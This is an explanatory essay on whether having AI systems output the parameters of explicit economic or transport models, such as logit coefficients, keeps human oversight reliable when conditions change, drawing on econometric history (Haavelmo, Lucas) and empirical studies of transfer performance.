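# Making AI systems answer in the parameters of an explicit domain model: does it keep oversight reliable when conditions change?

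## What does it mean for an AI system to answer in the parameters of a model?

An AI system that makes predictions usually takes in facts about a case and outputs the predicted result, such as a crop yield or the share of commuters who will drive. Less commonly, the AI system outputs values for the parameters of a domain model, an explicit set of equations or rules for how some part of the world works, and the domain model computes the result. These parameter values are called a structurally parameterized output. For a traffic forecast, the parameters might be how much commuters dislike a minute of travel and how much they dislike paying a dollar. For a flood forecast, one parameter might be how fast the soil drains.

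Answering in parameters is attractive because it could help with oversight. An overseer, meaning the person or institution that must decide whether to rely on the system, cannot check a forecast about conditions nobody has seen yet. But the overseer can compare parameters such as a drainage rate or a dislike of waiting with measurements other people have made. There is some reason to expect these parameters to stay the same when prices or policies change. If they do, checking them now could give the overseer grounds to trust the forecast.

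This approach combines ideas from separate literatures and has no track record as a single established method. Econometricians have debated since the middle of the twentieth century which parameters stay the same when policy changes. Transport researchers and economists have built neural networks that output such parameters, mainly to improve forecasts and capture how people differ, not to oversee AI. AI safety researchers have proposed checking an AI system's plans inside an explicit model. Evidence for one of these parts does not necessarily apply to the others.

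### Two designs

A direct predictor is a rule, y = f(x), that goes straight from the facts about a case, x, to the outcome, y. Annie Liang's *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how analysts find such a rule by choosing a set of candidates and searching it for the one that best fits the data. Machine learning practitioners choose a very large set, while economists choose a small one with a structure they can interpret. Liang's example is predicting the sure payment a person would accept in place of a gamble. A neural network calculates the payment from the prizes and probabilities through intermediate quantities that typically mean nothing to a reader. The economist's formula has one adjustable number, which represents the person's aversion to risk.

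In the other design, a learned function turns the facts into parameters, θ = g(x), and a fixed domain model turns the parameters into an outcome, y = m(θ, t), where t is any input the domain model uses directly, such as prices. Farrell, Liang and Misra (2020), in *Deep Learning for Individual Heterogeneity*, use a neural network whose hidden layers lead to a "parameter layer", which feeds a "model layer". The researcher specifies how price affects purchases, and training determines only how the parameters vary from person to person. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, apply the same design to travel. Their network uses a traveller's characteristics to estimate their tastes for time and cost, and a standard choice formula turns those tastes into probabilities. Both are hybrid models, which join a neural network to a domain model.

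A structural parameter is meant to describe a lasting feature of people or things, and so to stay fixed under a stated class of changes. Galiani and Pantano (2021), in *Structural Models*, take "structure" to mean invariance to changes in the environment, but no parameter is invariant to every change, so the class has to be specified. Ransom's lecture notes, *Introduction to Structural Models*, illustrate this with gravity. Timing falling objects gives a good estimate of gravitational acceleration on Earth, but that number is no use on Mars, where one needs a model of what determines the acceleration, chiefly the planet's mass.

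A reduced-form model fits the observed relation between inputs and outcomes without describing what produces it. Ransom explains that the term originally had a narrower meaning: a structural model solved so that only the outcomes are on the left-hand side of the equations. Many economists now use it for estimates from randomized or nearly randomized comparisons. In the broad sense used here, a direct predictor is a reduced-form model no matter how large its network is.

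### A commuter's choice

Take a commuter who can drive or take the train. Driving takes 20 minutes and costs $4. The train takes 35 minutes and costs $2. The domain model is a logit, the workhorse formula for choices of this kind, which Small, in *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling*, derives from the idea of random utility. Each option has a utility made of a part the analyst can compute and a random part the analyst cannot see, and the commuter takes the option with the higher total. Let the computable part be minus 0.1 per minute and minus 0.5 per dollar:

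- V(drive) = −0.1 × 20 − 0.5 × 4 = −4.0
- V(train) = −0.1 × 35 − 0.5 × 2 = −4.5

If the random parts follow a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of driving depends only on the gap between these two numbers:

- P(drive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(drive) − V(train)))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

So 62% of commuters in this position drive. A direct predictor could give the same 62%, but the logit also gives the value of travel time. A minute of travel lowers the commuter's utility as much as spending 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 dollars, so an hour of travel time is worth $12.

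An overseer can roughly check that number against published values. *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026), a US Department of Transportation (USDOT) presentation for grant applicants, uses $21.80 an hour in 2024 dollars. Caltrans (2026), California's transport department, lists the same figure as the federal value for local personal travel, beside its own $16.45 in 2021 dollars. Federal rules count commuting as personal travel (USDOT, 2024). USDOT's *Revised Departmental Guidance on Valuation of Travel Time in Economic Analysis* (2016) sets the federal figure at half of median hourly household income, rather than measuring it directly, and gives 35% to 60% as the plausible range. Applied to $21.80, that range runs from about $15 to $26. A value of $12 falls below it, but a standard logit in *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks for Discrete Choice with Network Effects* (2025)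 gave $12.64. A value of $12 should lead the overseer to ask whether these commuters are poorer than average, but it does not show that the system is wrong.

An analyst can also work out a value of time for a direct predictor by changing time and cost slightly and seeing how the predicted choice changes. *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025) estimates one for language models by having them rank travel options and fitting a logit to the rankings. With flexible networks the results are often strange. A general-purpose graph network in *Designing Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* implied negative values of time for many travellers. Two of the networks in *DeepLogit* (2025) implied that a longer ride makes an option more attractive on trips under 40 minutes. In *Alternative Graph Neural Networks* (2025) the median values mostly resembled those of standard logits, but several networks gave extreme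 values for some individuals. An overseer could catch errors like these in either design. But with a direct predictor someone computes the value of time after the forecast is made, while the two-step design is supposed to use it to produce the forecast.

The logit itself may be misspecified, meaning that no parameter values make the domain model match the process that produced the data. In Liang's gambling example, no value of risk aversion makes the formula fit people who misjudge probabilities. To measure the effect of a modest omission, Han and colleagues generated 14,000 artificial choices from a logit in which the value of time depended on combinations of income, full-time work and flexible hours, then fitted logits that left out some of the combinations. The estimated values of time were off by about $1.70 an hour, or 10%, an error few overseers would notice. The choice probabilities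 were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with less than one point for a logit of the right form.

### What "conditions change" can mean

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it is used in. The term covers at least three situations, and a domain model helps more with some than with others.

In one kind of change, the system faces inputs outside its data, such as new prices or travel times, but the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. Farrell and colleagues studied this using an experiment in which a South African lender sent out loan offers at randomized interest rates. They fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees), a neural network and a logit to data on 40,507 recipients, to estimate the chance that a person applies at a given rate. Over the rates actually offered, a smoothed forest, the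 network and the logit all gave believable demand curves. Beyond those rates, the forest's demand stayed flat however high the rate went, so revenue grew without limit and the best price was infinite. The network had closely tracked the logit on the observed rates but departed from it sharply beyond them. Only the logit gave a reasonable best price. "Reasonable" here is a judgement from economic theory, because no one observed how these borrowers would respond to a rate of 200%, and Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation rests on assumptions, not data. The logit's advantage is that a person wrote its assumptions down, so someone else can dispute them.

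The relation itself may also change. Suppose the railway installs good Wi-Fi, and each minute on the train now lowers a commuter's utility by 0.08 instead of 0.1. Times and fares stay the same, but the share who drive falls from 62% to 45%. A direct predictor still gives 62%. The logit with its old coefficients does too, because the coefficient on train time, which was assumed to stay fixed, has changed.

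The remaining case is a change in the rules people respond to. Suppose employers were refunding half of all travel costs when researchers collected the data. Commuters then paid only half of each posted price, and 73% of them drove. A direct predictor fitted to posted prices reproduces the 73%. When the refunds stop, its inputs do not change, so it still predicts 73%, while the true share drops to 62%. A domain model that includes the refund, with a coefficient of minus 0.5 per dollar the commuter actually pays, predicts both shares correctly. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. Galiani and Pantano use the example of an income tax to show when the extra structure is worth having. A reduced-form estimate is enough to learn how wages affect hours of work, provided wages varied for reasons unrelated to the workers. But an analyst may need the workers' underlying preferences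 to forecast their response to a tax with complicated brackets that nobody has faced before.

### Four conditions

For parameters to make oversight reliable, four things have to be true of them, and each can fail while the other three hold.

A parameter is invariant if it keeps the same value across the changes in question. In the Wi-Fi case, only invariance fails. The old coefficients were correct, the data could have determined them, and an overseer could have verified them the week before the installation. USDOT's 2016 guidance acknowledges that its own figures may not be invariant, because the value of saved time depends on the traveller, the trip and the alternatives, and there is "no assurance in principle" that these will be stable.

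A parameter is identified when the available data allow only one value for it. Ransom stresses that this depends on the kind of data, not the amount. Suppose every commuter in the data faces the same two options, driving for 20 minutes at $4 or a 35-minute trip at $2. The data then show only that 62% drive. Coefficients of −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar reproduce that share, but so do −0.05 and −0.125, which imply a value of time of $24 an hour. Data on a million more commuters facing the same options would not separate the two pairs. A $3 toll on driving would, because the original pair predicts that 27% will still drive and the alternative predicts 53%. If the original pair is correct, the federal range for the value of time would not help, since it includes $24 but not $12. Identification is harder with flexible networks. Han and colleagues call it a fundamental challenge that many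 networks can fit the same data equally well and not all of them give reasonable behaviour.

A reported parameter is faithful if the prediction depends on it in the role its name describes. Suppose crowding lowers the train's utility by a further 0.75, so that 78% of commuters drive, but the domain model has no term for crowding. If the cost coefficient is known to be −0.5, only a time coefficient of −0.15 reproduces the 78%, and the system reports a value of time of $18 an hour. The commuters' true time coefficient is still −0.1, and the reported one is larger because it includes the effect of crowding. A survey that asked them to trade minutes against dollars on an uncrowded train would reveal the gap. This is called compensation, because the network has changed a parameter to make up for a fault in the domain model. The forecast then fails when travel time changes but crowding doesn't.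 If the railway cuts the trip to 25 minutes, the model predicts that 44% will drive, while the real share is 56%.

Checkability means that an overseer has an independent way to tell a right value from a wrong one. The value of time is a ratio of two coefficients, so checking it does not establish their size. Doubling the coefficients from −0.1 and −0.5 to −0.2 and −1.0 still values an hour at $12, but raises the share who drive from 62% to 73%. USDOT warns that its values of time cannot predict how many travellers will choose a given mode, partly because that depends on how many are close to indifferent. So even if a system correctly reports −0.1 and −0.5, and for the right reasons, an overseer who can only compare them with published values of time cannot tell them from the doubled pair. Records of how many people switched after an earlier fare change would distinguish the two pairs, if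 such records exist.

Even with all four in place, a forecast can be wrong because it also needs auxiliary inputs, which are quantities that the domain model uses but does not explain. In this example, travel times are auxiliary inputs. The 27% forecast for the $3 toll assumes that driving still takes 20 minutes. If the toll reduces traffic and the drive drops to 15 minutes, the same correct coefficients give 38%.

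## Why would a parameter stay the same when conditions change?

In the 1930s, econometricians repeatedly found that equations that fit past data closely failed on new data, with no sign in the fit that they would. Trygve Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944) explained why this happens and what sort of equation should last longer. Haavelmo had been a student and assistant of the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch (Bjerkholt and Dupont-Kieffer, *Ragnar Frisch and the Probability Approach*). He took his key term, autonomy, from a memorandum Frisch wrote for a 1938 conference.

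### Autonomy

Haavelmo illustrates autonomy with a car. Someone driving on a flat, dry road could measure the top speed at each position of the gas pedal and get a table good enough to drive by. The table would stop working as soon as some part of the engine wore out, and it would be no use on a hill. The laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold in both cases, because each describes one part of the mechanism whatever the other parts are doing, so they have much more autonomy than the table.

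Haavelmo defines autonomy using the set of all structures the economy might have in any situation worth considering. Some of them satisfy a given relation, such as a particular demand curve. The larger this subset is compared with the whole set, the more autonomous the relation. The subset's size depends on how the structures are weighted, since some are more important or more credible than others. Haavelmo calls a relation made by combining several others a confluent relation, and the pedal table is one. A confluent relation is never more autonomous than the relations it combines, and usually less, because it depends on all of them.

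Autonomy concerns changes that could happen, not only those that did, so a fragile relation can have a good track record for decades if nothing disturbs it. Data can also hide an important factor. Haavelmo separates a factor's potential influence, meaning how much the outcome would move if the factor moved, from its factual influence in a particular dataset. On a road that has never had a toll, tolls have no factual influence on driving, however strongly drivers would react to one. Logic and mathematics alone are not enough to distinguish an autonomous relation from a confluent one, and Haavelmo wrote that finding autonomous relations is "a matter of intuition and factual knowledge; it is an art".

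### Which parameters a decision needs

An analyst rarely needs to know the whole mechanism. Jacob Marschak argued in a 1953 essay, *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction*, that the parameters worth knowing are the ones the decision requires. Economists now call this Marschak's maxim.

In the commuter example, a $3 toll on driving cuts the share who drive from 62% to 27%. Before the toll, driving is ahead of the train by 0.5 units of utility. With a cost coefficient of 0.5 per dollar, the toll subtracts 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which leaves −1.0, and 1 / (1 + exp(1.0)) ≈ 0.27. The maxim saves work here because the calculation doesn't use the time coefficient. For this decision, an overseer has to check the cost coefficient but can ignore a dispute over the value of time, unless the toll also speeds up traffic.

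A direct predictor that was trained on data without tolls and ignores the new one still predicts 62%. This comparison slightly favors the logit, because someone could add the $3 to the driving cost before running the predictor, which would then respond as it had learned to respond to cost. In either design, the forecast assumes that commuters treat a dollar of toll like a dollar of fuel. This claim of invariance could be false, since drivers might resent a toll, or barely notice one they pay by electronic tag.

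Whether −0.5 counts as structural therefore depends on the change being considered. Leonid Hurwicz's 1962 definition makes structure "relative to the domain of modifications anticipated" (quoted in *Equilibrium Counterfactuals*, Chemla and Hennessy, 2019). Hurwicz added that two people considering different changes will probably disagree about which equations are structural. For example, a transport planner thinking about tolls could reasonably call the coefficient on train time structural, but a railway manager about to install Wi-Fi could not.

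### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists routinely used large statistical models to compare policies. Many implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such comparisons provided no useful information, even though the models forecast well over short periods.

A small example shows the problem. Suppose that only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, because firms hire more when prices rise faster than they had planned for:

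unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

Inflation has moved up and down around an average of 2% for years, and people expect 2%. Put 2 in place of expected inflation and the equation becomes

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

A regression on past data finds this line, which fits well. Suppose the government then raises average inflation from 2% to 6%. The regression forecasts unemployment of 6 − 3 = 3%, which is correct as long as people still expect 2% inflation. Once they expect 6%, the unexpected part of inflation averages zero and unemployment averages 5%, no lower than when inflation averaged 2%.

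The regression failed because its intercept of 6 was 5 plus half of expected inflation, and the policy changed expected inflation. In Haavelmo's terms, the regression is a confluent relation that combines how firms hire with what people happened to expect.

Forecasters can miss this for a long time. Lucas observed that they routinely shifted a model's intercept after a run of errors, which improved their forecasts. Doing so here gives 8 − 0.5 × inflation, which fits the new conditions. But the corrected line still implies that raising inflation to 10% would bring unemployment down to 3%, and that prediction would fail as the earlier one did. So a record of accurate short-term forecasts, kept up by regular refitting, is poor evidence that a model can predict the effects of a new policy.

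Lucas made the general point with an equation, y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)), where y describes the state of the economy, x includes the policy, θ is the list of parameters and ε is random noise. Comparing policies means running the equation with different paths for x, which makes sense only if F and θ stay the same whichever path the government picks. But F and θ summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on how they expect x to change. Holding F and θ fixed means assuming that people's expectations would stay the same even if the policy changed. Lucas wrote that the founders of econometrics, including Marschak, had anticipated most of this.

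In the unemployment example the slope survived and only the intercept moved. Slopes can move too, as in Lucas's example of household spending. Households spend a share k of what they take to be their lasting income, and they estimate lasting income from past pay. Working from the formulas Lucas gives, an extra dollar of pay this year raises spending by k(1 − βλ), where β is the rate at which households discount the future and λ is how slowly old pay fades from their estimate. The best value of λ depends on r, the variance of lasting changes in income divided by the variance of temporary ones:

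λ = 1 + r/2 − √(r + r²/4)

With k = 1 and β = 0.95, if lasting changes are typically a tenth the size of temporary ones, then r = 0.01, λ is about 0.90, and households spend 14 cents of an extra dollar. If the government then stops handing out one-off rebates and the two kinds of change become equally large, r rises to 1, λ falls to about 0.38, and households spend 64 cents. An AI system that had reported "households spend 14 cents of each extra dollar" would have given a true, well-estimated number with a clear economic meaning, but it would have been useless for judging the new policy. The parameters k and β, which help determine that number, are more likely to stay the same.

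### When people see the policy coming

Much structural modelling since then has been a response to Lucas. The analyst estimates people's preferences and constraints, then computes what they would do under a new policy. Chemla and Hennessy argue that the usual way of estimating these models does not meet Lucas's own standard. In these models, people believe that the current policy will last, or that it changes for reasons unrelated to the analyst's work. Real people may know that the government is about to act on the analyst's results, and they adjust in advance.

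Chemla and Hennessy give the example of company debt. Interest payments reduce a company's tax bill, so companies borrow more when taxes are high, and they borrow less when bankruptcy would be costly. An analyst can therefore estimate the cost of bankruptcy from how much companies borrow. But companies that expect a tax cut borrow less even before it happens, because their debt will save them less tax in the future. An analyst whose model leaves out this expectation will attribute the low borrowing to high bankruptcy costs. Chemla and Hennessy calibrated a standard model to the 2017 US tax cut and found that this mistake overstates bankruptcy costs eightfold.

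A simplified version shows how the error arises. Let u be the true parameter. The analyst observes behaviour m = u + b × e, where e is the policy people expect and b is how strongly they react to it. The current policy is 0, and the government will set the new policy equal to the analyst's estimate, û. If the analyst assumes that people expect no change, then e = 0 and the estimate is û = m. But people foresee the new policy, so e = û, which gives û = u + bû, or û = u / (1 − b). The analyst therefore reports two thirds of the true value when b = −0.5, twice the true value when b = 0.5, and a value with the wrong sign when b = 2.

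Chemla and Hennessy also offer a correction that works under some technical conditions. The analyst assumes that people expect some provisional policy, estimates the parameter on that assumption, works out the best policy for that estimate, and repeats with the new policy until the estimate stops changing. If u = 2 and b = 0.5, and people correctly expect a policy of 2, then m = 3. If the analyst starts with an expected policy of 0, the successive estimates are 3, 1.5, 2.25 and 1.875, and they eventually settle at 2.

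The parameter u is invariant throughout this argument. The error arises in inferring the parameter from behaviour, so the objection is about estimation, and preferences may still last. The eightfold figure comes from a calibrated example in which companies foresee the policy correctly, and it does not measure the error in any published study. In an earlier version of their paper, Chemla and Hennessy concede that the link from econometric evidence to decisions may still be weak in many settings. But they also extend the argument to anyone who infers a parameter of forward-looking people and may act on it, including a firm that estimates its customers' tastes to set prices. An AI system doing that job would have the same problem, which would grow as customers came to understand how the system worked.

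### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians have turned the idea of autonomy into a procedure for choosing a predictor's inputs. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016), in *Causal inference by using invariant prediction*, observe that if a model includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the relation between causes and outcome should stay the same when something disturbs the other variables. Their method uses this stability to look for the causes. The analyst collects data from several environments, such as different experiments, and tests every subset of the inputs to see whether a single regression, with the same coefficients and error distribution, fits all the environments. The method reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes. With high probability, all of these are direct causes.

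In one of their examples, the activity of one yeast gene varied much more when researchers knocked out various other genes than it did in undisturbed yeast. The difference was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the activity of a second gene. The second gene's activity is therefore a candidate cause of the first's.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The environments differ in ways that affect the inputs and leave the outcome's own mechanism alone. A toll satisfies this, because it changes the cost of driving. Wi-Fi on the train does not, because it changes how commuters weigh time.
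- The data include all the direct causes. Peters and colleagues mainly treat the case with no hidden variables that influence the outcome, although they extend the method to some others.
- The random part of the outcome has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the causes.

The environments must also differ enough. With only one environment, the empty set of inputs passes the test, so the method returns no inputs. That is the right result, because data from a single set of conditions cannot show which relations would still hold if conditions changed.

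### Do causal predictors transfer better?

If causes have stable effects, a predictor that uses only causes should lose less accuracy in a new place. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset was divided into domains, such as groups of patients or respondents, and some domains were held back for testing. For each task, Nastl and Hardt used existing research to sort the features into groups. In the diabetes task, they classed 4 of the 25 features as clearly causal: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. A wider group of 17 "arguably causal" features also included ones such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but can also change because of a diagnosis. For the main results, they trained many kinds of model on each group, about 42,000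 models in all.

Within the margin of error, models that used every feature were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, in both the original and the new domains. On 7 tasks, models limited to clearly causal features did little more than predict the most common answer. Accuracy dropped significantly less between the original and new domains with all features on 7 tasks. The causal models had the smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where they always predicted the majority outcome. Five tasks included features that are consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure, which diabetes makes more likely. In all five, adding these features to the causes improved accuracy in the new domain. Five machine learning methods designed to find invariant relations did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

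Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory but cast doubt on whether its assumptions hold in ordinary datasets. The theory guarantees the best possible worst-case performance when inputs may shift by any amount, and a predictor built for the worst case can easily do worse than others when the shift is mild. They also defined causes so strictly that in two of the hospital tasks, only 5 of 7,491 features qualified.

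Later replies have mostly tried to explain the finding, and none overturns it. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines three of the datasets with the largest gaps. Many features that Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features that relation barely changed. So the premise that causal relations are the stable ones did not hold in these data, perhaps because some features were mislabelled or some causes were unmeasured.

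*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) argues that extra features help because they carry some information about unmeasured causes. For example, US states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, and if a dataset does not record the rules, the relation between a household's income and its benefits will differ from state to state. In later results from Reddy and colleagues, a boosted-tree model scored 69.9% in new domains with the clearly causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. A standard neural network did slightly better with the arguably causal features than with the full set, 73.8% to 73.3%. A good part of the original gap seems to have come from the strict definition of a cause.

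Machlanski and colleagues also constructed a case in which the causal predictor predicts better. In its simplest form, let y = x + s × r + noise, where x is the causal feature, r is the other feature, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. In the training data, s = 1. In the new domain, a model that uses both features then has an average squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², and a model that uses only x has 1 + s². If s stays at 1, the errors are 1 and 2, so leaving out r doubles the error. If s flips to −1, they are 5 and 2. The model that uses only x has the lower error once s falls below 0.5, half its training value. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, accordingly argue that a benchmark is a fair test of causal methods only if the misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker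 in the new domain.

Two papers from 2026 support the view that whether a parameter stays the same depends on the size of the shift. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that builds new features for a predictor, using an estimated causal graph as a loose guide. In one test, the researchers shifted the inputs but kept the causal mechanisms fixed, so the theory's main assumption held by design. *CAFE* reports that the system's accuracy fell about a quarter to a third as much as that of the strongest methods guided by correlation. On US census data, where nobody could guarantee that assumption, the system kept 91% to 95% of its performance when it moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018.

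Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, ask when causal knowledge helps an analyst who also has a few labelled examples from the new setting. They study linear models and assume causal knowledge has narrowed the choice to a few predictors. If two of these differ in error by Δ in the new setting, even the best algorithm needs on the order of 1/Δ examples to pick the better one reliably. Large shifts make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot.

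These experiments all compare sets of inputs, and none of the predictors contained a domain model. Most of the shifts were differences between places or groups of people, with no new policy involved. The experiments do show that calling a relation causal is weak evidence that it will stay the same. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee and done much less in California. The effect can be real in both states but differ in size.

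### Stating what a parameter is invariant to

An overseer who is told that a parameter is "structural" also needs to know which changes that covers. A usable claim about the commuters would be that the cost coefficient is −0.5 per dollar the commuter actually pays and should hold for tolls and fare changes of up to $3 over the next year, provided incomes stay about the same. Someone can argue with each part of that claim. The words "actually pays" extend it to cases where employers start or stop refunding travel costs. The one-year limit leaves out people who would move house because of the toll.

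The claim is that the coefficient stays the same when prices change, so records of earlier fare changes are much stronger evidence for it than accurate forecasts at constant prices. The overseer should also ask whether commuters already knew about the toll when researchers collected the data. If some had bought annual rail passes because they expected the toll, the data would understate how many people drive when they expect no toll, and the coefficient could be wrong even before the toll starts.

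## Do structural models predict better than machine learning when conditions change?

If structural parameters stay the same when conditions change, a model built on them should forecast outcomes under the new conditions better than a machine learning model that predicts those outcomes directly. Researchers have compared the two approaches using experiments with gambles, hospital closures after disasters, and a school subsidy program in Mexico. Machine learning usually predicted better on average. Structural models predicted better when the forecast had to go well beyond the training data, though sometimes only slightly.

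### Gambles in 44 subject pools

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 44 groups of people who were shown gambles with two possible prizes and named the sure payment they valued equally. The data came from 14 earlier papers, one covering 30 countries, and each group gave between 72 and 8,906 answers.

The comparison involved two economic formulas and two machine learning methods. Expected utility theory has one adjustable number, for aversion to risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, which also allow for people misjudging probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. The machine learning methods were a random forest and kernel regression, which estimates the value of a new gamble from the answers to similar ones.

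Andrews and colleagues first trained and tested each method on answers from the same pool, holding back a tenth of them at a time for testing. Both machine learning methods predicted better than both formulas in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% larger than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% larger.

They then trained each method on one pool and tested it on another, for all 44 × 43 = 1,892 combinations. They scored the results in two main ways:

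- *Transfer error* is a method's error in the new pool after training on the old one.
- *Normalized transfer error* divides the transfer error by the lowest error that any of the methods reaches after training on the new pool itself.

The second measure is useful because some pools are harder to predict than others. If a forest trained on another pool has an error of $6, and the best method trained on the new pool has an error of $3, the forest's normalized error is 2. A score of 1 would mean that the forest predicts as accurately as the best method trained on the new pool.

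The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of normalized error was 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. The two did about equally well in the easiest transfers, but the forest's bad cases were much worse. If the pools are like random draws from one large collection, the score for a new pool will fall inside such a range with a probability of at least 2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1, or just over 81%. The forest's disadvantage shrank when Andrews and colleagues trained on three pools instead of one.

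The disadvantage mostly disappeared when people in different pools valued the same gambles. In the 30-country study, participants in 29 countries valued the same 27 gambles, and those in the other country valued 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the test with only these countries, the methods had indistinguishable ranges of transfer error. The normalized scores still differed somewhat, but prospect theory and the forest were closer than in the full data.

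An example adapted from their paper shows why. Suppose people in the training pool value a 50% chance of $10 at $3. If z dollars have a utility of z^a, expected utility theory implies that 0.5 × 10^a = 3^a, so a is about 0.576. A decision tree trained only on this gamble predicts $3 for every gamble.

Now take both to a pool where people value the same gamble at $4. Both predict $3 and miss by $1. Take them instead to a pool with a new gamble, which pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and which people value at $11. The tree still predicts $3, although nobody can win less than $10. The formula gives

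0.1 × 20^0.576 + 0.9 × 10^0.576 ≈ 3.95

which is the utility of about $10.87.

The forest's poor transfer does not seem to come from memorizing quirks of the people in the training pool. That should also have made it do worse than the formulas when the gambles were the same, and it did not. Prospect theory is also not very rigid. Liang describes a measure of restrictiveness on which 0 means that a model can fit any pattern and 1 means that it does no better than a crude baseline. For gambles with two prizes, prospect theory scores only 0.28.

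The formulas helped because they could be used to value gambles that nobody in the training pool had seen. But when the people changed, both the formulas and the forest failed. Attitudes to risk differ between countries, so the formulas' parameters changed too.

Andrews and colleagues also found that they could largely predict the forest's disadvantage from the gambles, without using anyone's answers. In three of the pools, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the forest had trained on one of these pools, its error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory. In all other cases, the ratio averaged about 1.4. An overseer can run this sort of check before a forecast is due, since it requires only the inputs from the training data and the new conditions.

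The study is less informative about policy changes. The 81% guarantee requires the new pool to come from the same collection as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues think this is unlikely when a forecaster trains a model on data from before a reform, such as Boston's change to school choice, and predicts what happens after it.

### Six hospital closures

Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *How Do Machine Learning Algorithms Perform in Predicting Hospital Choices?*, studied a change more like a policy reform. Between 1994 and 2013, an earthquake in California, tornadoes in Georgia and Oklahoma, and Superstorm Sandy in New York closed six hospitals but left most of the surrounding areas fairly intact. Patients who would have used those hospitals had to go elsewhere. Raval and colleagues trained every model on admissions from before each disaster and tested it on admissions afterwards, leaving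 out the period right around it. The training sets ranged from about 7,000 to 97,000 admissions.

Their structural model was a logit in which a patient's utility from a hospital depends on its quality and the travel time, with weights that vary with patient characteristics such as age and diagnosis. The machine learning models used the patient's zip code instead of travel time, along with medical and personal details. Most were decision trees or combinations of trees, which sort patients into groups and predict from the share of each group that went to each hospital.

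The machine learning models' training data included no closures, so the researchers had to add an assumption about where the closed hospital's patients would go. They removed that hospital and scaled up the other shares in proportion. If 60% of a group had used the closed hospital, 30% hospital A and 10% hospital B, the new forecast was 75% for A and 25% for B. The logit makes the same assumption about each individual patient. The machine learning forecasts therefore also relied on theory, because they took this step from the logit.

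Averaged over the six closures, the best machine learning models correctly predicted 46% of patients' choices, and the logit predicted 40%. Predicting that every patient would go to the most popular hospital was right 29% of the time. The two best models were a random forest and gradient-boosted trees, which add trees one at a time to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

Many of these patients would never have used the closed hospital, so the closure barely affected them. Raval and colleagues therefore grouped similar patients and calculated what share of each group had used it. The forest was right 24% more often than the logit in groups where fewer than 10% had used the hospital, and 12% more often in groups where more than 30% had.

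The order reversed for some patients of Sumter Regional Hospital in Georgia, which had held half of its market before a tornado destroyed it. In groups where at least half of the patients had used Sumter, every machine learning model did worse than the logit, but the differences were small. The forest was right about 1% less often than the logit, and the boosted trees 4% to 5% less often. Across all patients in the Sumter area, no model differed significantly from the logit once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

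A single decision tree had an extreme form of the problem at Sumter, where in 538 cases it gave a 100% probability to the hospital that no longer existed. Everyone the tree had grouped with those patients had gone to Sumter, so there were no other hospitals' shares to scale up, and the researchers had to use averages from the patients' zip codes instead. The logit can still make a forecast for such patients because it uses data from other patients to estimate how much people dislike travelling.

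Raval and colleagues also measured how much each model contributed to a combined forecast. They treated every pairing of a patient with a hospital as one observation, scored 1 if the patient went there and 0 if not, and regressed these scores on the probabilities from all the models. They required the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. A model gets a low weight if it adds little to what the others already provide, even if it is fairly accurate by itself. The table shows the average weights, in percent:

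| Model | Before the disaster | After the disaster | After, in groups where at least 30% had used the closed hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with travel time | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Random forest | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 67 | 43 | 27 |
| Single decision tree | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| Logit with automatically chosen variables | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| Simple grouping of patients | 0 | 2 | 3 |

At Sumter, the weight on the logit rose from 11% before the tornado to around half afterwards. No one could have calculated the later weights in advance, because they depend on where patients went after the disaster. An analyst who tested the models in the usual way, on held-back data from before the disaster, would have concluded that the logit was hardly worth including. That test ranked the models in roughly the right order for the average patient after the disaster and identified the best model overall,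 but it did not show the logit's value for the patients the closure affected most.

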